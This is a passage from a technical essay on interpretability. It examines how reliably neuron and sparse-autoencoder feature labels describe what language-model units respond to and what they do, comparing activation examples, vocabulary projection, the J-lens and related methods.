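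The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median band of a feature's activations scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Weighting the bands equally makes strong activations count for more than their share of firings, which is why the lyrics neuron gets 82% by this method and 20% by counting firings. The method was therefore fairly lenient towards neurons with a clear pattern in their strongest activations, yet the median neuron still scored 0. But only one rater scored the 162 units, and they came from a tiny model, so the results aren't a good estimate for current models.

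The features also fitted their labels less well at low activations. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Across all its activations, the figure was 81%. A weak activation is therefore poor evidence that a particular token is Arabic, although 25% is still almost 200 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training tokens.

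Most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. This share is a sensible measure in a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the token scores is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues expect strong activations to matter more in deeper models too, but concede that they have no conclusive argument for this.

Some weak activations that look like mistakes are correct. For a feature labelled "DNA", the team wrote an automatic test that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The feature also fired on "TGG AGT", which the test rejected because of the space, and on the characters 5'- before a sequence, where it helped the model predict the DNA that followed. In all but two of the displayed cases where the feature and the test disagreed, the feature was right. Relying on the test would therefore have made the label seem much less accurate than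 it was.

### Feature absorption

A label can also cover cases in which the unit doesn't fire. In sparse autoencoders, one cause is feature absorption, where a narrower feature fires instead of a general one in some cases that the general feature's label covers. Arora and colleagues mention absorption as one reason to study neurons instead of learned features.

The cause is the penalty on activity in the autoencoder's loss. Suppose the model represents a tabby as the vector *c* and a Persian cat as *c* + *p*, where *c* and *p* have length 1 and are at right angles. The autoencoder could learn a "cat" feature along *c* and a "Persian" feature along *p*. A Persian cat would activate both at 1, for a total activity of 2. But if the "Persian" feature pointed along *c* + *p* instead, it could reconstruct the Persian cat's vector by itself, and the "cat" feature would stay at zero. If feature vectors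 have length 1, as they usually do, the total activity would then be √2, or about 1.41.

Both arrangements reconstruct the two cats exactly. Using only the "Persian" feature for Persians takes less activity, so training favours that arrangement, and the "cat" feature ends up firing on tabbies but not on Persians.

All of this feature's examples, strong and weak, would be about cats, and it would score 100% on every measure in the lyrics table. To find what the feature misses, a researcher has to start from the label, collect texts about many kinds of cat, and check which ones don't activate it.

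The Arabic feature has a gap that looks like absorption. In a random sample of texts, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Someone using the feature to detect Arabic would repeatedly miss this common prefix. That is worse than missing occasional tokens at random, because more data would not average out the error.

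Autoencoders can also split a general concept among many narrow features. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. The label "the" would be much too broad for any of them.

The activity penalty is part of the autoencoder's training, so training a language model doesn't push its neurons into this arrangement. Neurons could still divide a concept among themselves for other reasons, and their top examples wouldn't show that either.

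### Are neurons in newer models easier to label?

In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still assumed in *NeuronScope* that polysemantic neurons are widespread, a premise that was in dispute by the end of the year. They proposed a system of several AI agents to describe these neurons, arguing that it is hard to capture several meanings in a single pass over the examples.

Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks its evidence for superposition was misread. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure expected of superposition.

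InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no neurons that seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these didn't combine unrelated things either. This is good evidence that InceptionV1's design made its neurons hard to interpret, but because it is an image network, the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of language models.

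For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs and found a compatible result: a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with a median score of 0 out of 14, or with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's project found interpretable in GPT-2 XL. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things. Bricken and colleagues asked whether one specific explanation fitted the whole range of activations, while Cammarata's "one main job" allows for offshoots. But this can't explain the whole gap, because a score of 0 means that the rater had no explanation to begin with. Better tools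 and newer models may explain the rest, but nobody seems to have run the new tools on the old models to separate the two effects.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure could easily change. Counting weaker activations tends to add related topics. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The figure also depends on the layer and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. Counting only strong activations raises the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures to about 97%, though the samples are fairly small.

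The tools can also make a neuron's firings look less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated firings came just before the word "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection, much as the automatic DNA test did.

Cammarata argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to additional, related inputs as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these inputs would think the neuron was polysemantic.

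This explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but it doesn't make a short label more accurate. A researcher who had named the neuron "do it yourself" would still be surprised when it fired on "iy". The 90% can therefore include neurons whose labels, based on top examples, are incomplete. Cammarata would presumably count the lyrics neuron as having one main job if its other 8,000 firings were on poems and concert reviews, even though the label "song lyrics" covers only a fifth of its firings.

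### How much do weak activations matter?

One defence of top examples is that weaker activations hardly affect what the model does. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP block in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

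This is good evidence that most activations are dispensable on most text, but a small average rise in loss can still include large rises on a few tokens. The overall rise would also be 2.9% if loss almost quadrupled on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest, assuming both groups started with the same average loss.

The result also supports a label based on top examples less than it may seem to. Tigges and colleagues ranked the neurons on each token and kept the strongest, whereas a list of top examples comes from ranking the tokens for one neuron. If 7.8% of activations are kept, an average neuron is kept on 7.8% of the tokens that reach its expert. That is 7,800 firings for every 100,000 such tokens, and the researcher who wrote the label may have read twenty. The cut-off also varies from token to token, because it depends on how strongly the other neurons fire. The lyrics neuron would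 be kept at an activation of 1 on a token where the others fired weakly, but might be dropped at 6 where they fired strongly.

The same study provides some evidence about what happens in those 7,800 cases. Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits around each neuron and grouped similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest, and the others had only a few important modes. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but if most have one dominant mode, a label based on the strongest activations will often be right about the activations that matter.

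In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that produce its lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. A description of the lyrics neuron might give a large weight to lyrics and smaller weights to whatever else activates it.

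The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a lot depends on which activations count as "highest". The lyrics neuron's top 20 activations add up to about 220, or 1% of its total of 20,000, while all its activations above 2 make up 58%. So the very top of a neuron's range can contribute almost nothing even when its strong activations as a whole contribute most of the effect. The findings do differ on whether the top examples resemble the merely strong ones. Tigges and colleagues' modes suggest that they usually do in one recent model, but Oikarinen and Weng's result is a reason to check each neuron before assuming it.

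### The test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token goes through the whole MLP block, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token without letting loss rise by more than 2.9%.

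In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
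| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share is more useful for someone labelling a single neuron. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is among those needed on 21.5% of tokens, or 430,000 tokens in a dataset of 2 million. In the smallest model, it is among those needed on 758,000 tokens. A label has to describe far more than the top twenty examples in both models, but it can ignore more of the weak activations in the larger one.

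The number matters more to someone who wants to explain a whole prediction by reading labels. If one neuron in ten lacks a single main job, as Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B suggests, about 29,000 of the 286,000 neurons needed on each token would have doubtful labels. That is a worst case, and a narrow question may involve far fewer neurons. The verb-agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 200.

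The post measures how many neurons a model needs, not what they mean, so despite its title it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. The increase would also fit Cammarata's picture, in which a larger network replaces one general car neuron with many specific ones. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

The post weakens the 7.8% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. That is still sparser than the dense Gemma models.

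The router may also make an expert's neurons look easier to label than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective, activating most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only when inneratom-ai looked at the tokens the router had sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead made the neurons look almost as selective. If a router sent mostly recipes to one expert, the top examples for many of that expert's neurons would be recipes, and the label "cooking" would describe the routing better than what the neurons respond to. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the problem may be smaller there.

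## When do a neuron's top output tokens misdescribe its effect?

A researcher who distrusts lists of activating texts can instead label a neuron by projecting its output vector onto the vocabulary and taking the top tokens. The vector is fixed, so the label doesn't change with the dataset, and there are no weak activations to overlook. But vocabulary projection treats the vector as though it went straight to the unembedding matrix, with no later layers and nothing else in the residual stream. This is a fair approximation for many neurons in the last few layers. For other neurons, the top tokens can be irrelevant to what the neuron does, and sometimes the neuron makes them less likely.

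### Effects that pass through later layers

In a 36-layer model, a neuron in layer 16 adds its output to the residual stream, and any of the 20 later layers can respond to that output before the model scores any token.

The earlier toy model had the token vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1). Suppose the residual stream has a third coordinate that is zero for all three tokens, so their scores don't depend on it directly. A neuron with the output vector (0.05, 0, 3) then scores 0.05 for cat, 0.04 for dog and 0 for car, so its label would be "cat".

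Now suppose a neuron in a later layer adds half the third coordinate's value to the second coordinate. When the first neuron's activation is 1, the third coordinate rises by 3, so the later neuron adds 1.5 to the second. The total change is (0.05, 1.5, 3), which adds 1.5 to car's score, 0.94 to dog's and only 0.05 to cat's. The best label for the first neuron is therefore "car", even though that token is last in its list.

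The number of indirect routes grows quickly with depth. Write *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the responses of two later layers to a small change in the stream, and *I* for the change itself, which the stream carries forward unaltered. The combined effect is

(*I* + *A*₂)(*I* + *A*₁) = *I* + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₂*A*₁

Vocabulary projection keeps only *I*, the direct path. With 20 later layers, the full product has 2²⁰ terms, about a million. Most are presumably tiny, and the direct path may well be the largest single term, but researchers can't tell from the token list how much the others add up to. Some of the other paths go through attention to later positions in the text, so a neuron that helps the model choose a word five tokens later can have a projection that looks like noise.

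Tigges and colleagues avoid this problem by tracing which later neurons use a neuron's output. In the toy model, that would lead them to "car".

### Do the layers share coordinates?

An early layer might also use the stream's coordinates differently from the unembedding matrix. Suppose the second coordinate represents cats in the early layers, and a later layer moves this information to the first coordinate by adding (1, −1, 0) for every unit in the second. An early neuron that adds (0, 1, 0) ends up promoting "cat", but projecting its output directly through the unembedding matrix gives "car".

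The software package *Tuned Lens*, which reads a model's intermediate layers, does not unembed the stream directly because, according to its documentation, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". Instead, it learns a correction for each layer, a matrix *A* and a shift *b*, and unembeds *Ah* + *b*, where *h* is the stream. The correction is trained to make the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

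A lens that predicts the output better doesn't necessarily label neurons better. Its training rewards any pattern that correlates with the final output, whether or not the model uses it, although the paper's causal experiments indicate that the lens relies on features similar to those the model uses. The shift *b* is the same for every input. Adding it makes sense when decoding a whole stream, but it would put the same tokens near the top of every neuron's list, so a researcher reading a single output vector should leave it out.

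Shone and Dunlap say researchers moved away from neurons partly because they thought representations change between layers. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer had its own coordinates, a vector that promotes "cat" when a neuron adds it in layer 12 should promote something unrelated, or nothing, in layer 20.

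This is less surprising given that a layer can only add to the stream. For each concept it moved to new coordinates, it would have to cancel the old vector and write a new one. The tuned lens results are consistent with this, because halfway through the model the stream still lacks what later layers will add. Unembedding it can therefore give a poor prediction even if every vector in it already has its final meaning. The trained matrix *A* may partly work by predicting those additions.

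Layers can share coordinates that differ from the unembedding matrix's. Suppose layers 5 to 30 all used the second coordinate for cats, and only the last few layers moved that information to the first, where the unembedding matrix reads it. A neuron's output would then have the same effect anywhere in layers 5 to 30, but plain projection through the unembedding matrix would be wrong in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, correct for this by reading output vectors with the J-lens. The finding is most useful for comparing neurons in different layers, or for treating a neuron as what they call a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector added with a strength that depends on the text.

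### A direction that no token's score depends on

The toy neuron's label is wrong even in the last layer, where no later layer can respond to the neuron's output. The model normalises the stream before the unembedding, which in a simple version means dividing the stream by its length. A stream of (4, 1, 0) has length 4.12. With an activation of 1, the neuron changes it to (4.05, 1, 3), which has length 5.14.

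| Token | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.97 | 0.79 | 41% | 40% |
| dog | 0.92 | 0.75 | 39% | 38% |
| car | 0.24 | 0.19 | 20% | 22% |

The neuron added 0.05 in the direction of "cat", but it added far more to the stream's length, so the division shrank all three scores. This moved the probabilities closer together and lowered the probability of "cat". An accurate label would be "makes the model less sure", which none of the tokens in the list sugg ​est.

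The effect also depends on what is already in the stream. An activation of −1 again lengthens this stream, and cat's score falls to 0.78. If the stream is (4, 1, 3) instead, the same activation sets the third coordinate to zero and shortens the stream, so cat's score rises from 0.78 to 0.97 even though the neuron has subtracted a little "cat".

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes entropy neurons, named after the measure of how spread out a model's predictions are. These neurons have unusually large weights and write mainly to directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Their main effect comes through the final normalisation, which scales the token scores up or down together. Stolfo and colleagues found them in a range of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper also describes neurons that raise or lower each token's score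 according to how common the token is. The top ten tokens for one of these might all be very common words, and a reader could easily mistake it for a neuron that has to do with grammar.

Normalising the neuron's own vector before projecting it, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. The vector (0.05, 0, 3) has a length of about 3, so dividing by that length gives cat 0.017, dog 0.013 and car 0, in the same order as before. Cat's score shrinks because of the length of the whole stream, which the neuron's vector doesn't contain.

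Including the normalisation step does account for the learned gains, which multiply each coordinate in real models. Leaving them out can change the ranking. Without the gains, the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0) gives cat 0.5, dog 0.46 and car 0.1. If the gains on the first two coordinates are 0.5 and 3, the vector becomes (0.25, 0.3, 0) and the scores are dog 0.38, car 0.3 and cat 0.25, so cat drops from first place to last. The plain projection that Avrahamy and colleagues use, *wU*, has no normalisation step.

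A quick way to catch neurons like the one in the example is to compare the token scores with the length of the vector. A vector of length 3 that pointed straight at "cat" would score 3. The example's vector scores 0.05, so nearly all of it points in directions other than "cat".

### Every vector has a top ten

The top scores can be high even for a vector of random numbers. If its scores follow a bell curve over 128,000 tokens, the top ten will be about 3.8 or more standard deviations above the average because there are so many tokens. A score of 4 standard deviations would be ordinary among them.

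Those ten tokens may even look related, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT did, because a direction that happens to score well on "cat" probably also scores well on "cats" and "kitten". A token can also reach the top because its vector is very long, which gives it an extreme score from many directions. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", which the model hardly learned about in training, because some of them have vectors of extreme length.

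Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to test whether a token list is meaningful. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. In a vocabulary of ten tokens, a vector that scores 1 on one token and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 8.1. If it scores 1 on two tokens, the kurtosis is 3.25, and if it scores 1 on five, it is 1. When they measured kurtosis throughout the training of OLMo-2 7B, it rose sharply early on and became concentrated in the middle and final layers, so it reflects something the model learned. Token lists are also most likely to be meaningful in those layers.

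But kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 leaves it unchanged. The neuron with output vector (0.05, 0, 3) has the same kurtosis as one with (0.05, 0, 0), though the first lowers the model's confidence and the second does almost nothing except promote "cat". High kurtosis is therefore evidence that the list has a clear theme, but not that the theme describes the neuron's main effect.

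### Separating several themes in one neuron

A vector with low kurtosis can still be meaningful. A neuron that promotes both weather words and musical instruments would have "storm", "guitar", "rain" and "violin" mixed at the top of its list, and a reader might dismiss it as noise. Avrahamy and colleagues' main contribution is ROTATE, a method that separates such themes using only the neuron's weights.

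It starts from a weight vector *w* and turns it into a nearby vector *v* whose token scores have higher kurtosis. The optimisation minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(*vU*)) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*)

The first term favours a list with a few extreme scores. The other two penalise *v* for pointing away from *w*, because otherwise every neuron could end up with the same very sharp list. Once the method has found a direction, it masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again from *w*. If the first direction is for weather, masking "storm" and "rain" makes the next search more likely to find the instruments. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each vector and call the results vocabulary channels. Together, the channels reconstruct the direction of the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

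A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and top activating examples, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed the test if the neuron activated significantly more strongly on the fitting texts, at the 5% level. The test covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of two models.

| Share of channels that passed | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
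|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best version with sparse autoencoder features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The random baseline passed much more often than the 5% expected by chance, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence. ROTATE's channels passed two to three times as often as the baseline, but in Gemma more than half of them failed.

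These results are for the gate vector, so they concern what activates the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues also applied the method to output vectors, and found that removing one channel selectively stopped the neuron from promoting the matching concept. This is better evidence than a coherent list of tokens, because it shows that the themes can also be separated in the running model.

They also tried reading the top tokens of *wU*, setting them aside, reading the next ones, and so on, much as a person would with a jumbled list. In Gemma, this did no better than chance. The ranking apparently doesn't list the themes one after another, so reading further down won't separate them.

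ROTATE depends on the vector and the unembedding matrix sharing coordinates, which is partly why the team chose the layers it did. In tests on other layers, it still beat the random baseline, but the largest gains were in the middle and late layers. It can't measure effects that pass through later layers, because it never runs the model.

### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deal with the later layers by measuring their average effect. They make a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and ask how much the final stream changes at that position and each later one. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Each entry is the change in one coordinate of the final stream for each unit of change in one coordinate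 at layer ℓ. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a vector *h*, they multiply it by *J*ℓ and then carry out the model's usual last steps:

scores = unembed(norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

In the first toy example, a later neuron added half of the third coordinate to the second, so the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by the output vector (0.05, 0, 3) gives (0.05, 1.5, 3), and the top token is correctly "car". The J-lens also corrects the example in which a later layer moved cats to another coordinate, because the Jacobian includes that move. If later layers never responded to anything, the J-lens would be the same as the ordinary logit lens. In the first example, the 0.5 would then be zero and the matrix would leave every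 vector unchanged.

Averaging over contexts can hide a neuron's effect. If the later neuron responds in only half of all contexts, the 0.5 becomes 0.25 and "car" still comes first. But if it adds to the second coordinate in half of the contexts and subtracts from it in the other half, the average is zero and the label goes back to "cat". The labeled neuron would then have a strong effect on "car" in every context, and the J-lens would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it is using that concept in that prompt. Averaging is a reasonable choice for a label meant to hold across many texts.

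The J-lens doesn't correct the error in the normalisation example. Its Jacobian ends at the final stream, before the last normalisation, and the lens then normalises the neuron's vector instead of the stream it is added to. For a neuron in the last layer, the lens ranks tokens in the same order as plain projection. Extending the derivative through the normalisation wouldn't help much. At the stream (4, 1, 0), the derivative predicts that the neuron will raise cat's score by 0.0007, but the score falls by 0.18. The derivative misses this fall because adding to a coordinate that is zero lengthens the stream in proportion to the square of the amount added, and a first derivative has no squared terms.

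Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are also noisy and largely uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues find that most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, the set of directions that the J-lens picks out. Their examples of what models represent include a word's part of speech and the length of a line of text, which a model might track without being about to mention them. A neuron that tracks line length will still get a ranked list of tokens, even though the list is irrelevant to what the neuron does. The J-lens also has difficulty with concepts that need more than one token.

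### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Several groups have since tried to improve on the J-lens. By late November 2026, there were enough versions to fill a family tree, which mischief (2026) drew in *the logit lens zoo*.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* examines whether the early readouts are noisy because the early layers contain nothing to read or because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens keeps the J-lens procedure but changes how the derivatives pass through some components. One change concerns gated neurons, such as the earlier example with *g* = 2, *u* = 1.5 and an activation of about 2.6. If one credits each input with its effect while holding the other fixed, *g* and *u* get 2.6 each, for a total of 5.2. The R-lens halves each credit, so the two add up to the activation. It also treats the nonlinear part of Swish and the number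 each normalisation step divides by as constants.

The tests used prompts that require the model to think of something it doesn't write. For example, to complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the model has to think of "Mars". Other prompts involved misspelled words, rhymes, unnamed concepts and questions in other languages. The tests measured how often the expected token appeared in the lens's top ten. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture of experts, but it did better on every other model. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

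It often found the concept much earlier as well:

| Token in the prompt | Expected concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | layer 4 | never |

A lens could get results like these by readily showing common associations, whether or not the model was using them, so the post includes an ablation test. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the missing idea usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. So at least part of the noise in early layers came from the J-lens, not the model, and an early-layer neuron whose J-lens list looks like nonsense may be worth re-examining.

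The R-lens is no better suited to neurons that regulate confidence, because it treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, and those neurons work by changing that divisor.

The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, builds on both the J-lens and the R-lens. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives to the J-lens's average, so the J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate ideas more reliably than either other lens, though they ask readers to treat the post as preliminary.

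The filter makes sense for following a model's reasoning, but it may not suit labelling neurons. A top-ten list full of word fragments is a useful sign that the vector doesn't correspond to any word. If the filter replaces those fragments with other tokens, the list may look more meaningful than it is.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens layer by layer in two small models. The J-lens did better at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at only one of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post also checked whether common tokens were distorting the comparison. Both lenses include a constant term from the model's last step, and its correlation with token frequency was 0.66. Subtracting this term changed the ranks drastically, but the J-lens was still worse at all 11 layers.

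This fits the R-lens finding that some of these corrections help only in larger models. The J-lens also averages over effects at all later positions, so it isn't designed to be the best predictor of the next token. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the more elaborate lens gives better labels in a small model, and researchers first test many labelling methods on small models.

All of these lenses, including the refined versions, apply one fixed matrix at each layer, so a vector gets the same list of tokens however strongly the neuron adds it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A single list of tokens could hardly describe all four tasks. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but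 steered towards an unrelated one when added together.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show that the behavior is possible, not that it is common among neurons. A neuron's activation may also stay within a range where its effect is much the same, and Hewitt agrees that steering models by adding vectors often works well. The result about sums is harder to dismiss, because a neuron's output always reaches later layers added to the outputs of thousands of others.

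## What if a neuron's triggers and its effects differ?

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Somebody who read only the texts that activate it would probably call it polysemantic, even though its output alone would suggest a single function. Shone and Dunlap point out that an existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

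That description may still be right. The neuron helps to supply the word "John", so the word needn't appear in the text that activates the neuron. A neuron's input and output vectors are separate weights, and nothing in training requires them to match. A neuron that wrote back only what it had read would mostly strengthen information already in the residual stream. Getting from "author of the fourth Gospel" to "John" is more useful, and a neuron can help with that only if its input and output vectors differ.

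The sign of the activation creates a second problem. Shone and Dunlap report that this neuron's activations are always negative when its gate is open. With *g* = 3 and *u* = −2, for example, Swish(*g*) × *u* is about −5.7. A positive activation needs a negative *g*, and Swish never goes below about −0.28, so with the same *u* the activation can't exceed 0.56. Sorting texts from the highest activation down would therefore put weak activations at the top. Since "John" is also near the bottom of the neuron's token list, a researcher could follow both standard methods and still miss what the neuron does.

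### Many inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This estimate covers only the neurons' outputs. They read the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their hypotheses partly by switching neurons off.

This is compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated things. Suppose 100 neurons each fire on five unrelated topics. The output vector has a single theme in 99 of them and mixes "John" with "violin" in the other. All 100 are polysemantic in their inputs. But each neuron adds the same vector whichever topic activated it, so if they all fire equally often, only 1% of firings add two unrelated concepts to the stream together.

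Tigges and colleagues make the related argument that responses that look unrelated may share a pattern visible only in the computation they support. The "John" neuron and the GPT-2 neuron for "number" that fired on both chart positions and passports are good examples.

The 1% figure is a share of cases, not the share of neurons with mixed outputs. It also covers only concepts added *at once*, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. And if a vector combined "John" with something that no token expresses, such as line length, the J-lens would probably show only "John".

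### How well does each kind of label predict?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested input-based and output-based labels on 2,560 neurons of the same Llama model, 80 from each layer. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels from three kinds of evidence: texts that activated the neuron, tokens from vocabulary projection, and the tokens whose scores changed most when the team held the neuron at a high activation while the model read 32 random prompts.

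Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five, by any margin.

In the output test, the team amplified the neuron at four strengths while the model continued each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two other neurons chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

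| Evidence behind the description | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Activating texts, best of several descriptions | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Projected tokens | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens changed by amplification | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, in one prompt | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| All three, as separate descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

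The second row uses descriptions from the research group Transluce, which wrote several for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Even so, the chosen descriptions were barely better than guesses as descriptions of what the neuron does. The description that leaves out "John" is from the same project.

The output scores are worse than they look. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, a score of 36.9% means it recognised them about 5% of the time, and 45.8% means about 19%. Projected tokens are clearly better, but they still failed to identify the effects of most neurons.

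Some of this failure may be due to the neurons rather than the labels. Residual stream features did much better in the output test, at around 66%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make MLP units harder to steer. If amplifying a neuron changes the text only vaguely, even a correct description will be hard to match to the change.

The input scores also need to be corrected for chance. A description unrelated to a neuron should pass the input test about half the time, because one group of sentences has to have the higher average. The 71.2% score for projected tokens is therefore about 21 points above chance, compared with about 36 points for the 85.6% score. A neuron's output gives some information about its triggers, but less than the triggers themselves do.

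A label that joins the separate descriptions scores less than a point lower on the input test than activating texts alone, and 1.2 points lower on the output test than projected tokens alone. This makes it a good compromise for these neurons. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2, however, combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

### When both labels are right

The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

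| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They covered different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The projected tokens gave a broader concept than the texts did | 23% |
| They had no clear relation | 13% |

The two descriptions make sense together for the feature that fires on business competition and promotes "war". In another pair, the texts suggested political events and milestones, while the tokens suggested days, weeks and months. In a pair with no clear relation, the texts suggested notable places and organisations, and the tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose.

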